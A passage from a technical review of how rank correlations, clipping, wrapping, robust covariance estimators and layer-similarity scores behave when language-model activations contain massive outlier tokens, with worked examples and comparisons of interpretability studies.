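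The usual repair sets negative eigenvalues to zero, rebuilds the matrix and rescales its diagonal to 1. In this example, that restores the −0.5. Liu and colleagues note that some algorithms accept the unrepaired matrix, but others may fail on it.

For a spectrum, it may be simplest not to convert the rank correlations. Under the Gaussian copula, the results of Mitra and Zhang imply that, for large samples, the largest eigenvalue of the raw Spearman matrix is between 95% and 100% of the largest eigenvalue of the underlying correlation matrix, and that the range for Kendall is 64% to 100%. Either way, the spectrum is that of a correlation matrix, because ranking gives every dimension the same variance.

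Small errors in individual correlations can still add up across a spectrum. In the earlier model, which has 4,096 unrelated dimensions and one token in 128 shifted by about 11 in every dimension, PC1 held 50% of the variance after standardising, and the participation ratio was 4. Ranking reduces each false correlation from 0.5 to 0.023 and PC1's share to 2.3%. But the participation ratio is about 1,270 instead of 4,096, because the errors in all 8.4 million pairwise correlations have the same sign.

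### Neurons that fire together rarely

Suppose two neurons respond to legal citations, which make up 1% of the tokens. Both rise by ten standard deviations on those tokens and are otherwise independent. Their Pearson correlation is 0.50, but their Spearman correlation is 0.03.

Most researchers would want these neurons in the same group, but this pair has the same statistical form as two unrelated neurons that spike on the first token. Only $\varepsilon$ and the size of the shift differ, and a real pair could have any values of these. No formula that uses only the two columns of activations can separate the cases. The cases differ in which tokens are extreme, so someone has to look at those tokens, or exclude the spike tokens and compute Pearson's correlation on the rest.

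The formula $3\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$ is also an upper limit on the Spearman correlation that firing together can produce in otherwise independent neurons. To reach 0.5, they would have to fire together on 21% of all tokens. A correlation of 0.03 is still detectable in a large sample, since the standard error for a million independent tokens is 0.001. But a weak dependence across the ordinary tokens, such as both neurons drifting slightly with position, can easily produce 0.05 and rank an uninteresting pair above the citation neurons.

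Converting the rank correlation to the Pearson scale does not help, because the conversion assumes a Gaussian copula and the citation neurons do not have one. Both neurons are in their top 1% on one token in a hundred, whereas two jointly normal variables with a correlation of 0.03 would both be in their top 1% on about one token in 8,000.

Some evidence from image models suggests that extreme activations carry meaning that ranks lose. In *DORA*, Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022) measured distances between the output units of 16 image classifiers. To check whether units for related classes, such as two breeds of dog, were close together, they compared these distances with three measures of closeness in a dictionary of concepts and one based on word vectors. Distances based on Spearman correlation agreed with these measures slightly less well than those based on Pearson in 15 models, and equally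 well in the other. The average agreement was 0.40 for Spearman and 0.43 for Pearson in the eight models trained on ImageNet, and 0.44 and 0.46 in the eight trained on CIFAR-100.

Their own measure uses only extremes. It collects the images that activate each unit most strongly, records how all the units respond to them, and compares the resulting profiles. It scored 0.50 and 0.56. In a second test, the researchers trained a classifier on 200 classes of photographs and ten classes of handwritten digits, then tried to identify the digit units from the distances alone. On a scale where chance is 0.5, Pearson averaged 0.80, Spearman 0.71 and a pairwise version of their measure 0.90. Output units of image classifiers are an easy case because each has a known meaning and no attention sink interferes with the comparison. The result supports keeping the extremes that come from the content, but it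 is weak evidence about language models when the sample still contains spikes.

*Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025), a guide to predicting people's ratings of words, recommends computing both Pearson and Spearman correlations. It explains that a Pearson correlation above the Spearman one indicates that the association depends largely on words at the ends of the scale. Similarly, a large gap between the two coefficients identifies pairs of neurons whose extreme tokens are worth inspecting.

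Neither coefficient detects every kind of dependence. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), which correlates a probe's scores with a judge's ratings, warns that Spearman can be close to zero if one variable is high at both extremes of the other. Gated neurons can behave like this because they take large values of either sign. If neuron B is strongly positive whenever neuron A is strongly positive or strongly negative, the two groups of tokens can make opposite contributions to the correlation, which cancel.

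### Exact zeros and almost zeros

Some models, including the OPT family, use ReLU, which replaces every negative input with exactly zero. All tokens on which a neuron is off are then tied, and the usual practice is to give each of them the average of the ranks they occupy. (The popular shortcut $1-6\sum_t(R_t-S_t)^2/(n(n^2-1))$ is valid only without ties.)

Ties can completely change a rank correlation. If the two citation neurons are exactly zero on the other 99% of tokens, their Spearman correlation is above 0.999. Adding independent noise of one millionth to the zeros lowers it to 0.03, while Pearson's correlation stays at 0.99. Kendall's τ as defined above is 0.02 even without the noise, because it counts tied pairs as zero. The variant τ-b, which divides by the number of untied pairs, gives 0.995.

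Ties also remove much of the protection that ranks give against spikes, because when many values are tied, the ranks mostly reflect whether a neuron is on. Suppose two ReLU neurons fire independently, each on one token in a thousand, and both spike together on another one in a thousand. Their Spearman correlation is about 0.50, but it would be 0.003 if the neurons varied continuously and independently on the tokens without the shared spike.

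The sine conversions do not apply to such data. *Sparse semiparametric canonical correlation analysis for data of mixed types* (2018) treats each zero as a hidden normal value that fell below a threshold, estimates the threshold from the share of zeros, and derives a separate formula for converting Kendall's τ. *Fast computation of latent correlations* (2020) collects the formulas for continuous, binary and truncated variables in any combination. ReLU truncates its input in the same way, but the hidden value is the neuron's input before ReLU, which a researcher can record and correlate directly. This correlation measures something slightly different, because it also counts differences between two "off" tokens.

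GELU and gated neurons have the opposite problem. They are rarely exactly zero, so ranking spreads their tiny values over most of the range of ranks. When a GELU neuron is off on 90% of tokens, differences among those tokens make up 73% of the variance of its ranks. The ranking also puts these tokens in a misleading order. GELU turns an input of −0.75 into −0.17 and an input of −4 into −0.0001, so a strongly suppressed token ranks above a mildly suppressed one. Setting small values to zero before ranking would avoid this, but it creates ties and requires choosing a threshold.

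### Ranking the dimensions of one token

Timkey and van Schijndel compared tokens by ranking the values within each token's vector. If two unrelated vectors with 768 dimensions share a value of 100 in one dimension, and the other values have a variance of 1, their cosine similarity is about 0.93, but their Spearman correlation across dimensions is about 0.004.

Ranking the values within each token's vector protects comparisons between tokens from an outlier dimension. It can't replace ranking across tokens when comparing neurons. In a 768-dimensional vector, a dimension that is always the largest would receive rank 768 on every token, so its correlation with any other dimension would be undefined.

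### Comparing whole layers

Researchers often want to compare two layers and not two neurons, and CKA, the score that Chan and colleagues used, is still a common choice. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) uses it to compare 11 recording sites in every layer, pooling the same non-padding positions from all texts. An equivalent form of its formula makes its weakness easier to see. Let $K_{tu}$ be the dot product of tokens $t$ and $u$ in the first set of centred activations, and $L_{tu}$ the same for the second set. Then

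$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{t,u}K_{tu}L_{tu}}{\sqrt{\sum_{t,u}K_{tu}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{t,u}L_{tu}^2}},$$

which is the cosine between two tables of token similarities. A token that is 100 times as long as the others has a dot product with itself that is 10,000 times theirs, and CKA squares it again.

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, calculate what happens when two sets of activations are identical except that a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the points moves a long way in one direction. As the distance grows, CKA approaches

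$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\;\frac{\|m\|^2}{\overline{\|x\|^2}}\;\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}},$$

where $m$ is the average original position of the moved points, $\overline{\|x\|^2}$ the average squared length of all points, and PR the participation ratio before the move. All positions are measured from the overall mean. Suppose the first token of every 128 moves, the first tokens originally share a vector of typical length, and the participation ratio is 100. CKA then falls to 0.08, although 127 of every 128 tokens are exactly the same in both sets.

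In a language model, this could make the layer that produces the massive activations look like a drastic change in how the model represents text. The layers after it would look almost identical to each other because they share those activations. Davari and colleagues cite a similar case in which Nguyen and colleagues traced a block of apparently similar layers in large networks to a few dominant data points.

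Ordinal measures apply ranking to distances. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* proposes two of them. The triplet similarity index (TSI) is the share of triplets (A, B, C) for which two representations agree on whether A is closer to B or to C. The quadruplet similarity index (QSI) is the share of quadruplets (A, B, C, D) for which they agree on whether A is closer to B than C is to D. On both indices, identical representations score 1 and independent ones score about 0.5, regardless of the sample size or number of dimensions.

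The paper tests the measures on 1,000 random points in 50 dimensions and on 10,000 activation vectors from an image model. In each case it moves 2% of the points in random directions and compares the result with the original. As those points move farther, CKA collapses, and so do two scores based on shared nearest neighbours. These two scores choose neighbours by dot product, so one very long vector can disrupt the neighbourhoods of all the others. TSI stays near 0.94, the lowest value it can take here, because 94% of triplets contain none of the moved points. With one extreme token in 128, it could not fall below 0.976.

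The guarantee has the same drawback as it does for Spearman, because TSI would barely change if a layer really did represent 2% of the tokens in a new way. It also doesn't protect against outlier dimensions. Suppose one dimension has a standard deviation of 88 and 4,095 others have a standard deviation of 1. The large dimension contributes about 15,500 to the average squared distance between two tokens, and its contribution varies widely from pair to pair. The other dimensions together contribute about 8,200, and their total varies by only about 180. The order of the distances therefore depends almost entirely on the large dimension, so standardising each dimension first would be sensible.

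### Ranking millions of tokens

Spearman correlations take little computation. A researcher sorts each column once and then multiplies the matrix of ranks by its transpose, which takes the same work as a Pearson matrix. Kendall's τ takes more computation. With a million tokens ($n$) and 4,096 dimensions ($d$), it requires about $4\times10^{18}$ comparisons to cover every pair of tokens for every pair of dimensions. Liu and colleagues cite sorting methods that reduce the work from order $d^2n^2$ to order $d^2n\log n$.

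Memory is the bigger obstacle. Pearson's correlation needs only running sums, so a program can discard each batch of activations after using it, whereas an exact rank depends on the whole column. Gurnee and colleagues studied 98,304 neurons over 100 million tokens, and storing that many activations at two bytes each would take about 20 terabytes.

Approximate ranks are good enough for rank correlations. One can estimate 256 evenly spaced quantiles for each neuron from a sample of 100,000 tokens, then replace each activation in the full text with its bin number and keep the running sums needed to compute the correlations. If the sampled tokens are independent, the estimated percentile of any activation is very likely to be within half a percentage point of its true value. Rare strong activations all fall in the top bin, but exact ranks would also place them close together.

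You can also estimate Kendall correlations by sampling. You can draw a million random pairs of tokens, record which token has the larger value in each dimension, and multiply the resulting sign matrix by its transpose. For TSI, about 18,400 random triplets are enough to estimate the score to within 0.01 with 95% probability, regardless of the number of tokens.

Using fewer tokens is often the easiest solution. Liu and colleagues' error bound for Kendall's τ implies that, with a million independent tokens, all 8.4 million converted correlations between 4,096 dimensions will almost certainly be within about 0.02 of their true values. Neighbouring tokens in a text are not independent, so a sample spread across many documents is better than the same number of tokens from a few long ones.

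## How well do clipping and other robust estimators work?

Ranking changes every value in a column to reduce the effect of a few extreme ones, whereas Winsorising, or clipping, changes only the values beyond a limit, replacing them with the limit itself. The limit is usually three standard deviations from the mean, which works poorly here because the extreme tokens inflate the standard deviation.

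### Where should the limits come from?

A safer method measures distance from the median and estimates the spread with the median absolute deviation (MAD):

$$\mathrm{MAD} = 1.4826\;\mathrm{median}_t\,\bigl|x_t-\mathrm{median}(x)\bigr|.$$

The scaling factor makes the median absolute deviation (MAD) equal to the standard deviation for normally distributed data. The median and the MAD can become arbitrarily large only if about half of the tokens are extreme.

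In the running example, two unrelated neurons with a background variance of 1 both rise by 100 on one token in a thousand. Their standard deviation is 3.3, so clipping at three standard deviations lowers the extreme values only to about 10 and leaves a false correlation of 0.09. The MAD is still close to 1, so clipping at three times the MAD lowers the extreme values to 3 and the correlation to about 0.01.

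If the shift is 1,000 instead of 100, the ordinary limits widen and the correlation after clipping is 0.90, while with robust limits it is still 0.01. Ordinary limits also do badly in short sequences. With 128 tokens and a shift of 100, the correlation after clipping is 0.85, compared with 0.07 for robust limits.

In very short inputs, ordinary limits do nothing at all. A spike of size $a$ lies $(1-\varepsilon)a$ from the mean and contributes $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)a^2$ to the variance, so its distance in standard deviations is at most

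$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)a}{\sqrt{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}\,a} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}}.$$

When one token in ten is extreme, its value can be at most three standard deviations from the mean, however large it is. Clipping at three standard deviations therefore never changes the spike in prompts of ten tokens or fewer.

The MAD can fail for sparse neurons. If a ReLU neuron is exactly zero on more than half of the tokens, its median and MAD are both zero, and the limits would clip every activation to zero. Raymaekers and Rousseeuw assume that most of each column is roughly normal, which is plausible for many dimensions of the residual stream but not for a neuron that is usually zero.

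### Wrapping

Clipped spikes still count as values at the limit. Raymaekers and Rousseeuw propose a transformation called wrapping, which gives them no weight at all. The first step is to estimate each column's scale $\hat\sigma$ with the MAD and its centre $\hat\mu$ with a robust average. Each value then becomes $z = (x-\hat\mu)/\hat\sigma$, and the wrapping function replaces $z$ by

$$\psi(z)=\begin{cases} z & \text{if } |z|\le 1.5\\ q_1\tanh\bigl(q_2(4-|z|)\bigr)\,\mathrm{sign}(z) & \text{if } 1.5<|z|<4\\ 0 & \text{if } |z|\ge 4,\end{cases}$$

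with $q_1 \approx 1.54$ and $q_2 \approx 0.86$. A value of 2 becomes 1.45, a value of 3 becomes 1.07, and a value of 30 becomes 0. The last step converts back to the original units, $x^* = \hat\mu+\hat\sigma\,\psi(z)$, and computes an ordinary covariance or correlation matrix. If a column is normally distributed, 86.6% of its values stay exactly as they were.

The table applies these methods to the three examples from earlier, with one extreme token in a thousand.

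| Correlation on ordinary tokens | Shifts of A and B | Pearson | Clipped at 3 standard deviations | Clipped at 3 robust deviations | Wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 and 100 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 0.8 | 100 and 0 | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 0.8 | 100 and −100 | −0.84 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

Even without any spikes, wrapping estimates a correlation of 0.8 as 0.78, because it also changes moderately large values. A correction for this bias exists, but Raymaekers and Rousseeuw advise against it for large matrices because the corrected matrix can have negative eigenvalues.

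Without the correction, negative eigenvalues are impossible, as with unconverted Spearman correlations. If $Z$ is the matrix of transformed and centred columns, then $C = \frac{1}{n}Z^{\top}Z$, and the variance along any direction $v$ is

$$v^{\top}Cv = \tfrac{1}{n}\|Zv\|^2 \ge 0.$$

This holds for any method that transforms each column once, before computing the products. Methods that treat each pair of columns separately lack this guarantee, because they can compare B with one version of neuron A and C with another.

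Transforming the columns first also adds little computing time. On a laptop, with 1,000 observations and 5,000 dimensions, an ordinary correlation matrix took 16.8 seconds, a wrapped one took 17.4 seconds, and a popular pairwise method took 73 minutes. For millions of tokens, a researcher can estimate the medians and MADs from a subsample, as with approximate ranks.

Biweight midcorrelation, which is popular in studies of which genes are active together, follows the same principle. It multiplies each deviation from the median by the weight $(1-u^2)^2$, where $u$ is the deviation divided by nine unscaled MADs (about six standard deviations for normal data). Values more than nine MADs from the median get zero weight. It then divides each weighted column by its length and takes dot products, so the resulting matrix cannot have negative eigenvalues either.

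Estimators that resist outliers are usually somewhat less precise on clean data. The table gives each estimator's breakdown value and its efficiency relative to Pearson for normally distributed data with a true correlation of zero. The row for clipping at 3 follows from Raymaekers and Rousseeuw's formulas, and the other figures are theirs.

| Method | Breakdown value | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 0% | 100% |
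| Clipping at 3 robust deviations | 10% | 99.9% |
| Clipping at 1.64 | 23.5% | 95.0% |
| Clipping at 1.28 | 29.2% | 88.9% |
| Wrapping | 25.1% | 89.0% |
| Spearman | 20.6% | 91.2% |
| Signs only (above or below the median) | 50% | 40.5% |

Breakdown values are based on the worst possible placement of the outliers, so they understate the advantage of wrapping when the outliers are far away. In simulations with 10% of the points at three or five standard deviations, wrapping had a smaller error than all the other transformations tested.

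Wrapping can also reduce the effect of outliers on principal components. Raymaekers and Rousseeuw analysed a 23-second video of a car park, with 230 frames as rows and 921,600 colour values as columns. Two men walk through the scene, so every frame contains outliers in a minority of its columns. After wrapping, the first component essentially showed the background. Ordinary principal components and those based on Spearman ranks also included the men and some moving leaves. Clipping at 1.5 worked better than these two methods but less well than wrapping.

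However, wrapping doesn't reduce the influence of an outlier dimension that is large on all tokens, because it restores each column's scale. If one dimension has a standard deviation of 88 and 4,095 others have a standard deviation of 1, PC1 accounts for 65% of the variance both before and after wrapping. Wrapping also erases rare co-activation, reducing the correlation of the two citation neurons from 0.50 to zero.

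### Outlying cells and outlying rows

Clipping and wrapping treat each cell of the activation matrix separately, while norm filters and many classical robust estimators treat each row as a unit. Hubert and colleagues explain that row-based methods need at least half of the rows to be completely clean, and that they discard the good cells of a bad row, which cell-based methods keep. But clipping and wrapping can miss a cell that is wrong without being extreme in its column. In one of Hubert and colleagues' datasets, for example, a car's width is unusual only given its other features.

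Massive activations in the residual stream are outlying cells concentrated in a few rows and columns, so both approaches can work. Wrapping also keeps the token's other values, though these are of little use for a first token.

Inside the feed-forward blocks of later layers, a spike token is more like an outlying row, because it can shift thousands of neurons by a moderate amount. Suppose 4,096 unrelated neurons with variance 1 all shift by two standard deviations on one token in 128. Few individual values stand out, but the participation ratio falls from 4,096 to about 870. Clipping at three robust deviations raises it only to about 980, and wrapping raises it to about 2,500. The shifted rows would still be easy to recognise by their length, because they are more than twice as long as the others, whose lengths hardly vary, but a filter with a cutoff of five times the median length would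 miss them.

Clipping also leaves substantial distortion when the shared shift is larger. In the earlier example where PC1 has half of the variance, one token in 128 shifts by about 11 in each of 4,096 dimensions. Clipping at three robust deviations cuts PC1's share to about 7%, but the participation ratio is still only about 210. Wrapping removes almost all of this distortion because every shifted value is far beyond wrapping's cutoff of 4.

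### The minimum covariance determinant

The best-known row-based estimator is the minimum covariance determinant (MCD). It searches for the $h$ rows, at least half the total, whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, so it measures the volume of the cloud of points. In the example with a shift of length 1,000 on one token in 128, the determinant is about 7,750 with the extreme tokens and 1 without them.

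Trying every subset is impossible, so the algorithm improves a starting guess. *Random Subspace Learning Approach to High-Dimensional Outliers Detection* (2015) describes the steps. The algorithm takes $h$ rows and computes their mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. It then measures every row's squared distance

$$d^2(x) = (x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu),$$

keeps the $h$ closest rows, and repeats until the determinant stops falling. A final rescaling, explained in *Applications of robust estimators of covariance in examination of inter-laboratory study data* (2018), corrects for the fact that the most compact subset understates the true variance.

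These distances account for correlations, so the MCD can find rows whose values are unusual only in combination. It performed best overall in Raymaekers and Rousseeuw's simulations, and they recommend such methods up to about 20 dimensions. Beyond that, computing time grows quickly. With 1,000 observations, the MCD took 25 seconds for 100 dimensions and 27 minutes for 500, compared with 0.3 seconds for wrapping.

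The 2015 paper calls the MCD untenable at around 500 dimensions because inverting the matrix takes on the order of $d^3$ operations. This is less persuasive today, because a modern graphics processor can quickly do the roughly $7\times10^{10}$ operations needed for a single inversion with 4,096 dimensions. But the algorithm also has to compute distances for every token at every step, and it usually has to be run from several starting guesses.

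The number of tokens is rarely a problem. The determinant is zero for every subset unless the subset size $h$ exceeds the number of dimensions, and *The Minimum Regularized Covariance Determinant estimator* (2017) cites a common recommendation of more than five rows per dimension, or about 20,500 tokens for 4,096 dimensions. For smaller samples, the paper proposes a version that adds a regularising term to keep the determinant above zero. *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions* (Hubert, Debruyne and Rousseeuw, 2017) reviews this version and a faster algorithm.

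The minimum covariance determinant (MCD) has two other problems that more computing power would not solve. A given percentage change in any eigenvalue changes the determinant by the same percentage, so thousands of directions with hardly any variance can influence which tokens the MCD keeps. The estimated correlation between two neurons also depends on which other neurons are in the analysis.

Scattered outlying cells also cause problems in high dimensions. The MCD doesn't depend on the choice of axes, and Hubert and colleagues show that any covariance estimator with this property can fail when only about $1/d$ of the cells in each column are bad, or 0.02% with 4,096 dimensions. A newer variant, cellMCD, selects trustworthy cells instead of rows and by default keeps at least 75% of each column, but most estimators of this kind are practical only up to about 20 dimensions. For ordinary massive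 activations, a norm filter with a suitable cutoff removes the same tokens as the MCD with a tiny fraction of the computation.

### Truncated covariance matrices

Ke, Minsker and colleagues (2018), in *User-Friendly Covariance Estimation for Heavy-Tailed Distributions*, clip the products that make up a covariance instead of the activations. They compare tokens two at a time, because subtracting one token from another removes the mean without having to estimate it. For dimensions $i$ and $j$,

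$$\hat\Sigma_{ij} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{t<u}\mathrm{clip}_{\tau_{ij}}\!\left(\frac{(x_{ti}-x_{ui})(x_{tj}-x_{uj})}{2}\right),$$

where $\mathrm{clip}_\tau$ limits its input to the range from $-\tau$ to $\tau$. Let $v_{ij}^2$ be the average square of the unclipped product and $m$ half the number of tokens, rounded down. If

$$\tau_{ij} = v_{ij}\sqrt{\frac{m}{2\log d+\log(1/\delta)}},$$

then, with probability at least $1-2\delta$, no entry of the matrix is off by more than

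$$2\,\max_{i,j}v_{ij}\,\sqrt{\frac{2\log d+\log(1/\delta)}{m}}.$$

This bound requires finite fourth moments but not normally distributed data. For a million independent tokens and 4,096 uncorrelated normal dimensions with variance 1, it limits the largest error to about 0.03 at the recommended $\delta = 1/n$. Its advantage for heavy-tailed data is that it grows slowly as the required confidence increases. Reducing $\delta$ from 1% to 0.01% raises the bound in this example by about 10%, whereas the worst-case error of a plain average can grow tenfold.

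Clipping the entries separately can produce negative eigenvalues. For example, clipping the matrix $\begin{pmatrix}9&3\\3&1\end{pmatrix}$ at 3 gives $\begin{pmatrix}3&3\\3&1\end{pmatrix}$, whose determinant is −6.

The second estimator avoids this by shrinking whole difference vectors. With $y_{tu} = x_t - x_u$,

$$\hat\Sigma = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{t<u}\min\!\left(\frac{\|y_{tu}\|^2}{2},\,\tau\right)\frac{y_{tu}\,y_{tu}^{\top}}{\|y_{tu}\|^2}.$$

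Ke and colleagues call this spectrum-wise truncation, because $\|y_{tu}\|^2/2$ is the only nonzero eigenvalue of each pair's contribution. If the kurtosis along every direction is at most $K$, the error in any eigenvalue is, up to a constant factor, at most

$$\sqrt{K}\,\lambda_1\sqrt{\frac{r\,(\log d+\log(1/\delta))}{n}},$$

where $\lambda_1$ is the largest eigenvalue and $r$ is the total variance divided by $\lambda_1$. The error is in proportion to the largest eigenvalue, so the bound tells us little about much smaller ones.

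Both bounds concern the covariance of the distribution that generated the data, which here includes the spikes. Ke and colleagues call this "tail robustness" and contrast it with the classical aim of tolerating a fixed share of contamination. In the running example, pairing an extreme token with an ordinary one gives a product of about 5,000. With a million tokens, the formula sets $\tau$ at about 28,600, so the estimator clips nothing and the false correlation is still 0.91. Clipping would start only in samples smaller than about 27,000 tokens, and a sample of that size contains about 27 spikes.

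A researcher can choose a smaller $\tau$, but then the published guarantee no longer applies. In the example where PC1 has 65% of the variance, spectrum-wise truncation with $\tau$ set at twice the typical value of $\|y_{tu}\|^2/2$ acts like a soft norm filter and reduces that share to about 3%.

Ke and colleagues also describe a median-of-means estimator, which splits the data into groups, estimates each covariance within each group, and takes the median across groups. It doesn't need $\tau$, but it requires finite sixth moments. If each group consists of whole sequences, every group contains a first token, so the median is about as contaminated as the pooled estimate.

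### Can clipping make the spectrum worse?

Clipping reduces the spread of each column, but it can increase the variance along a direction that combines many columns. *Outlier-Robust Sparse Mean Estimation for Heavy-Tailed Distributions* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2022) gives an example. With probability $1/(2k)$, a vector is extreme, and each of its $d$ coordinates is independently $-\sqrt{k}$ with probability 2/3 or $2\sqrt{k}$ with probability 1/3. All other vectors are zero. Before clipping, the coordinates have mean 0 and variance 1 and are uncorrelated, so every eigenvalue of the covariance matrix is 1.

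Clipping at $\sqrt{k}$ shortens only the positive values. The extreme vectors now average $-\sqrt{k}/3$ in every coordinate, which gives them a shared direction. The paper shows that the largest eigenvalue rises to at least the order of $d/k$, and an exact calculation gives

$$\frac{4}{9}+\frac{d}{18}\left(1-\frac{1}{2k}\right).$$

With $k = 50$ and 4,096 dimensions, this is about 226. PC1's share of the variance rises from 0.02% to 11%, and every pair of unrelated dimensions has a correlation of about 0.11.

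Clipping can add variance along some directions when columns are skewed and have rare, large values on the same rows. Activations can have these features, so the spectrum is worth comparing before and after clipping. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that if the limits are wide enough and each coordinate's fourth moment is bounded, clipping can add much variance only along directions that combine many coordinates. In their example, the fourth moment is $3k$, which grows as the extreme vectors become rarer.

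### A test on eight language models

*Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* directly tests clipping on language models. The study computes the effective rank and participatio​n ratio of eight models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters (five Qwen2.5 models, two Llama 3 models and Mistral-7B), using the last layer by default. Models with lower values were better at continuing symbol sequences such as DYDYDY, and the researchers wanted to know whether outlier dimensions caused these differences.

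The researchers drew a random sample of 2,048 token vectors from 100 prompts. The largest dimension had about 9% of the variance on average, ranging from 1% to 17% across models, compared with 19% for the top five. They then clipped those five dimensions at three standard deviations and recomputed both measures.

After clipping, the models kept exactly the same order on both effective rank and participation ratio, and their participation ratios looked the same in the plot as before. The rank correlation with the sequence task was still −0.76 for effective rank and −0.69 for participation ratio.

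The result is good evidence that rare spikes in those five dimensions do not determine the ranking in the last layer. If one token in a hundred accounted for nearly all of a dimension's variance, clipping at three standard deviations would have removed about 90% of that variance and probably changed the measures.

Clipping is a much weaker test for dimensions that are large on most tokens. Clipping a normally distributed column at three standard deviations lowers its variance by only 0.5%, whatever its scale, so the measures would hardly have changed even if these dimensions largely determined them. These dimensions may well affect the measures. PC1 has at least as much variance as any single dimension, so in the model whose largest dimension has 17% of the variance, the participation ratio cannot exceed $1/0.17^2 \approx 35$. Standardising every dimension, or leaving out the top five, would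 test their influence better.

The result also doesn't apply to the middle layers, where the same study found nearly all the variance along one direction in all eight models. The study calls this a bottleneck, but like other compression valleys, it could come from massive activations. Clipping at three ordinary standard deviations might not reveal the cause. In the middle of Qwen-2.5-7B, where Delisle and Tan found 99.9% of the variance on PC1, removing 90% of the spikes' variance would still leave PC1 with about 99% of the remaining variance.

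## How does the choice of measure affect which neurons are grouped together?

Researchers often group neurons by turning a correlation matrix into a graph. Each neuron is a node, two nodes share an edge if their correlation exceeds a threshold, and a group is a set of nodes with many edges among them. Extreme tokens can both add a false edge to a neuron and remove its true one.

### A graph with four units

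Suppose that units 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.8 on ordinary tokens, that units 3 and 4 do too, and that all other pairs are unrelated. Every unit has a variance of 1, and one token in 1,000 raises units 2 and 3 by 100. The two-group model then gives these correlations:

| Measure | Pairs 1–2 and 3–4 | Pair 2–3 |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson, all tokens | 0.24 | 0.91 |
| Pearson, extreme tokens excluded | 0.80 | 0.00 |
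| Spearman | 0.78 | 0.003 |
| Clipped at 3 robust deviations | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| Pearson, each unit's top 1% of tokens set to 1 and the rest to 0 | 0.35 | 0.10 |

With an edge threshold of 0.5, Pearson's correlation on all tokens links only units 2 and 3. Ranking the values, clipping them and excluding the extreme tokens each restore the two true pairs.

Lowering the threshold to 0.2 doesn't solve the problem, because Pearson's correlation then produces the chain 1–2–3–4, which a simple clustering method would treat as one group. Keeping a fixed number of the strongest edges doesn't help either, because the false edge always ranks first.

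The grouping also depends on the length of the input. With one extreme token per sequence and a threshold of 0.5, the graph contains only the false edge when sequences are shorter than about 6,400 tokens. It forms the chain between 6,400 and 10,000 tokens, and contains only the two true pairs for longer sequences.

The last row of the table uses binary values, so an extreme token counts as one shared event however large its activations are. The true pairs now have the higher correlation, but the false link remains.

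If the rare token were a legal term rather than a spike, the edge between units 2 and 3 would be a real finding, but ranking would remove it.

### Where do researchers record activations?

Direct recordings of the residual stream capture the full size of every spike, and the spikes occur in the same few dimensions through most of the layers. In *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) build graphs from residual-stream dimensions, which they call neurons. In *FNF*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026) use these dimensions to test whether one model derives from another.

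In *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) record what each feed-forward block adds to the residual stream. A spike appears at full size in these recordings only at the layers that write or cancel it.

Three other studies record the neurons inside the block: Gurnee and colleagues' work on GPT-2, Singh and Sajjad's *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025), and *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, from the interpretability company Goodfire. These neurons receive a vector $x$ normalised to length $\sqrt{d}$ (before the learned scale), so the size of the spike cannot affect them directly. For a neuron with weight vector $w$, the product $w \cdot x$ is at most $\|w\|\sqrt{d}$, which is 64 with 4,096 dimensions and a weight vector of length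 one. A gated neuron multiplies two such products and can reach $64^2 = 4{,}096$, whereas each product would typically be about 1 if the token's vector pointed in a random direction.

The few neurons that write the spike can have activations about as extreme as those in the residual stream. Most other neurons are less affected, but each takes nearly the same value on every spike token, so those tokens can still shift many of them together.

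Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Looking Inside LLMs*, group attention heads instead of neurons. They compare the heads' queries using a variant of SVCCA, a similarity measure for sets of vectors, and keep a fixed share of the strongest links. They average each head's queries over the tokens of the model's answer, which excludes the prompt, including the first token.

| Study | Units | Tokens | Measure | First token |
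|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gurnee and colleagues | Feed-forward neurons | 100 million, in contexts of 512 | Pearson | Dropped if it is a BOS token |
| Zheng and colleagues | Residual-stream dimensions | Each text of 256–1,024 tokens separately | Pearson | Kept |
| Liu, Gao and colleagues | Outputs of feed-forward blocks | 100 texts per dataset for the shared networks | Independent components | Not stated |
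| Liu, Ning and colleagues | Residual-stream dimensions | 10 texts | Independent components, then Spearman | Not stated |
| Singh and Sajjad | Feed-forward neurons in three layers | Yes-or-no questions | Absolute Pearson above 0.8 | Not stated |
| Goodfire's study | Feed-forward neurons | Last token of 10 million prompts | Joint presence in a top five | Left out |
| Huang and colleagues | Attention heads | Average over answer tokens | SVCCA | Left out |

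### Correlating neurons in a single pass

Gurnee and colleagues could not store every activation, so they rewrote the Pearson correlation in terms of running sums:

$$r_{xy} = \frac{\sum_t x_t y_t - n\bar{x}\bar{y}}{\sqrt{\sum_t x_t^2 - n\bar{x}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_t y_t^2 - n\bar{y}^2}}.$$

The program needs a running mean and a sum of squares for each neuron, plus one matrix of summed products. For two models with 98,304 neurons each, that matrix has 9.7 billion entries and takes about 39 gigabytes at four bytes per entry.

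Removing a token from the sums requires running the model on it again, so researchers who keep a single set of sums have to choose the exclusions in advance. If they keep separate sums for first positions, delimiters and all other tokens, they can add these together as needed and compute the correlations with and without each group from a single pass. This requires storing one matrix per group.

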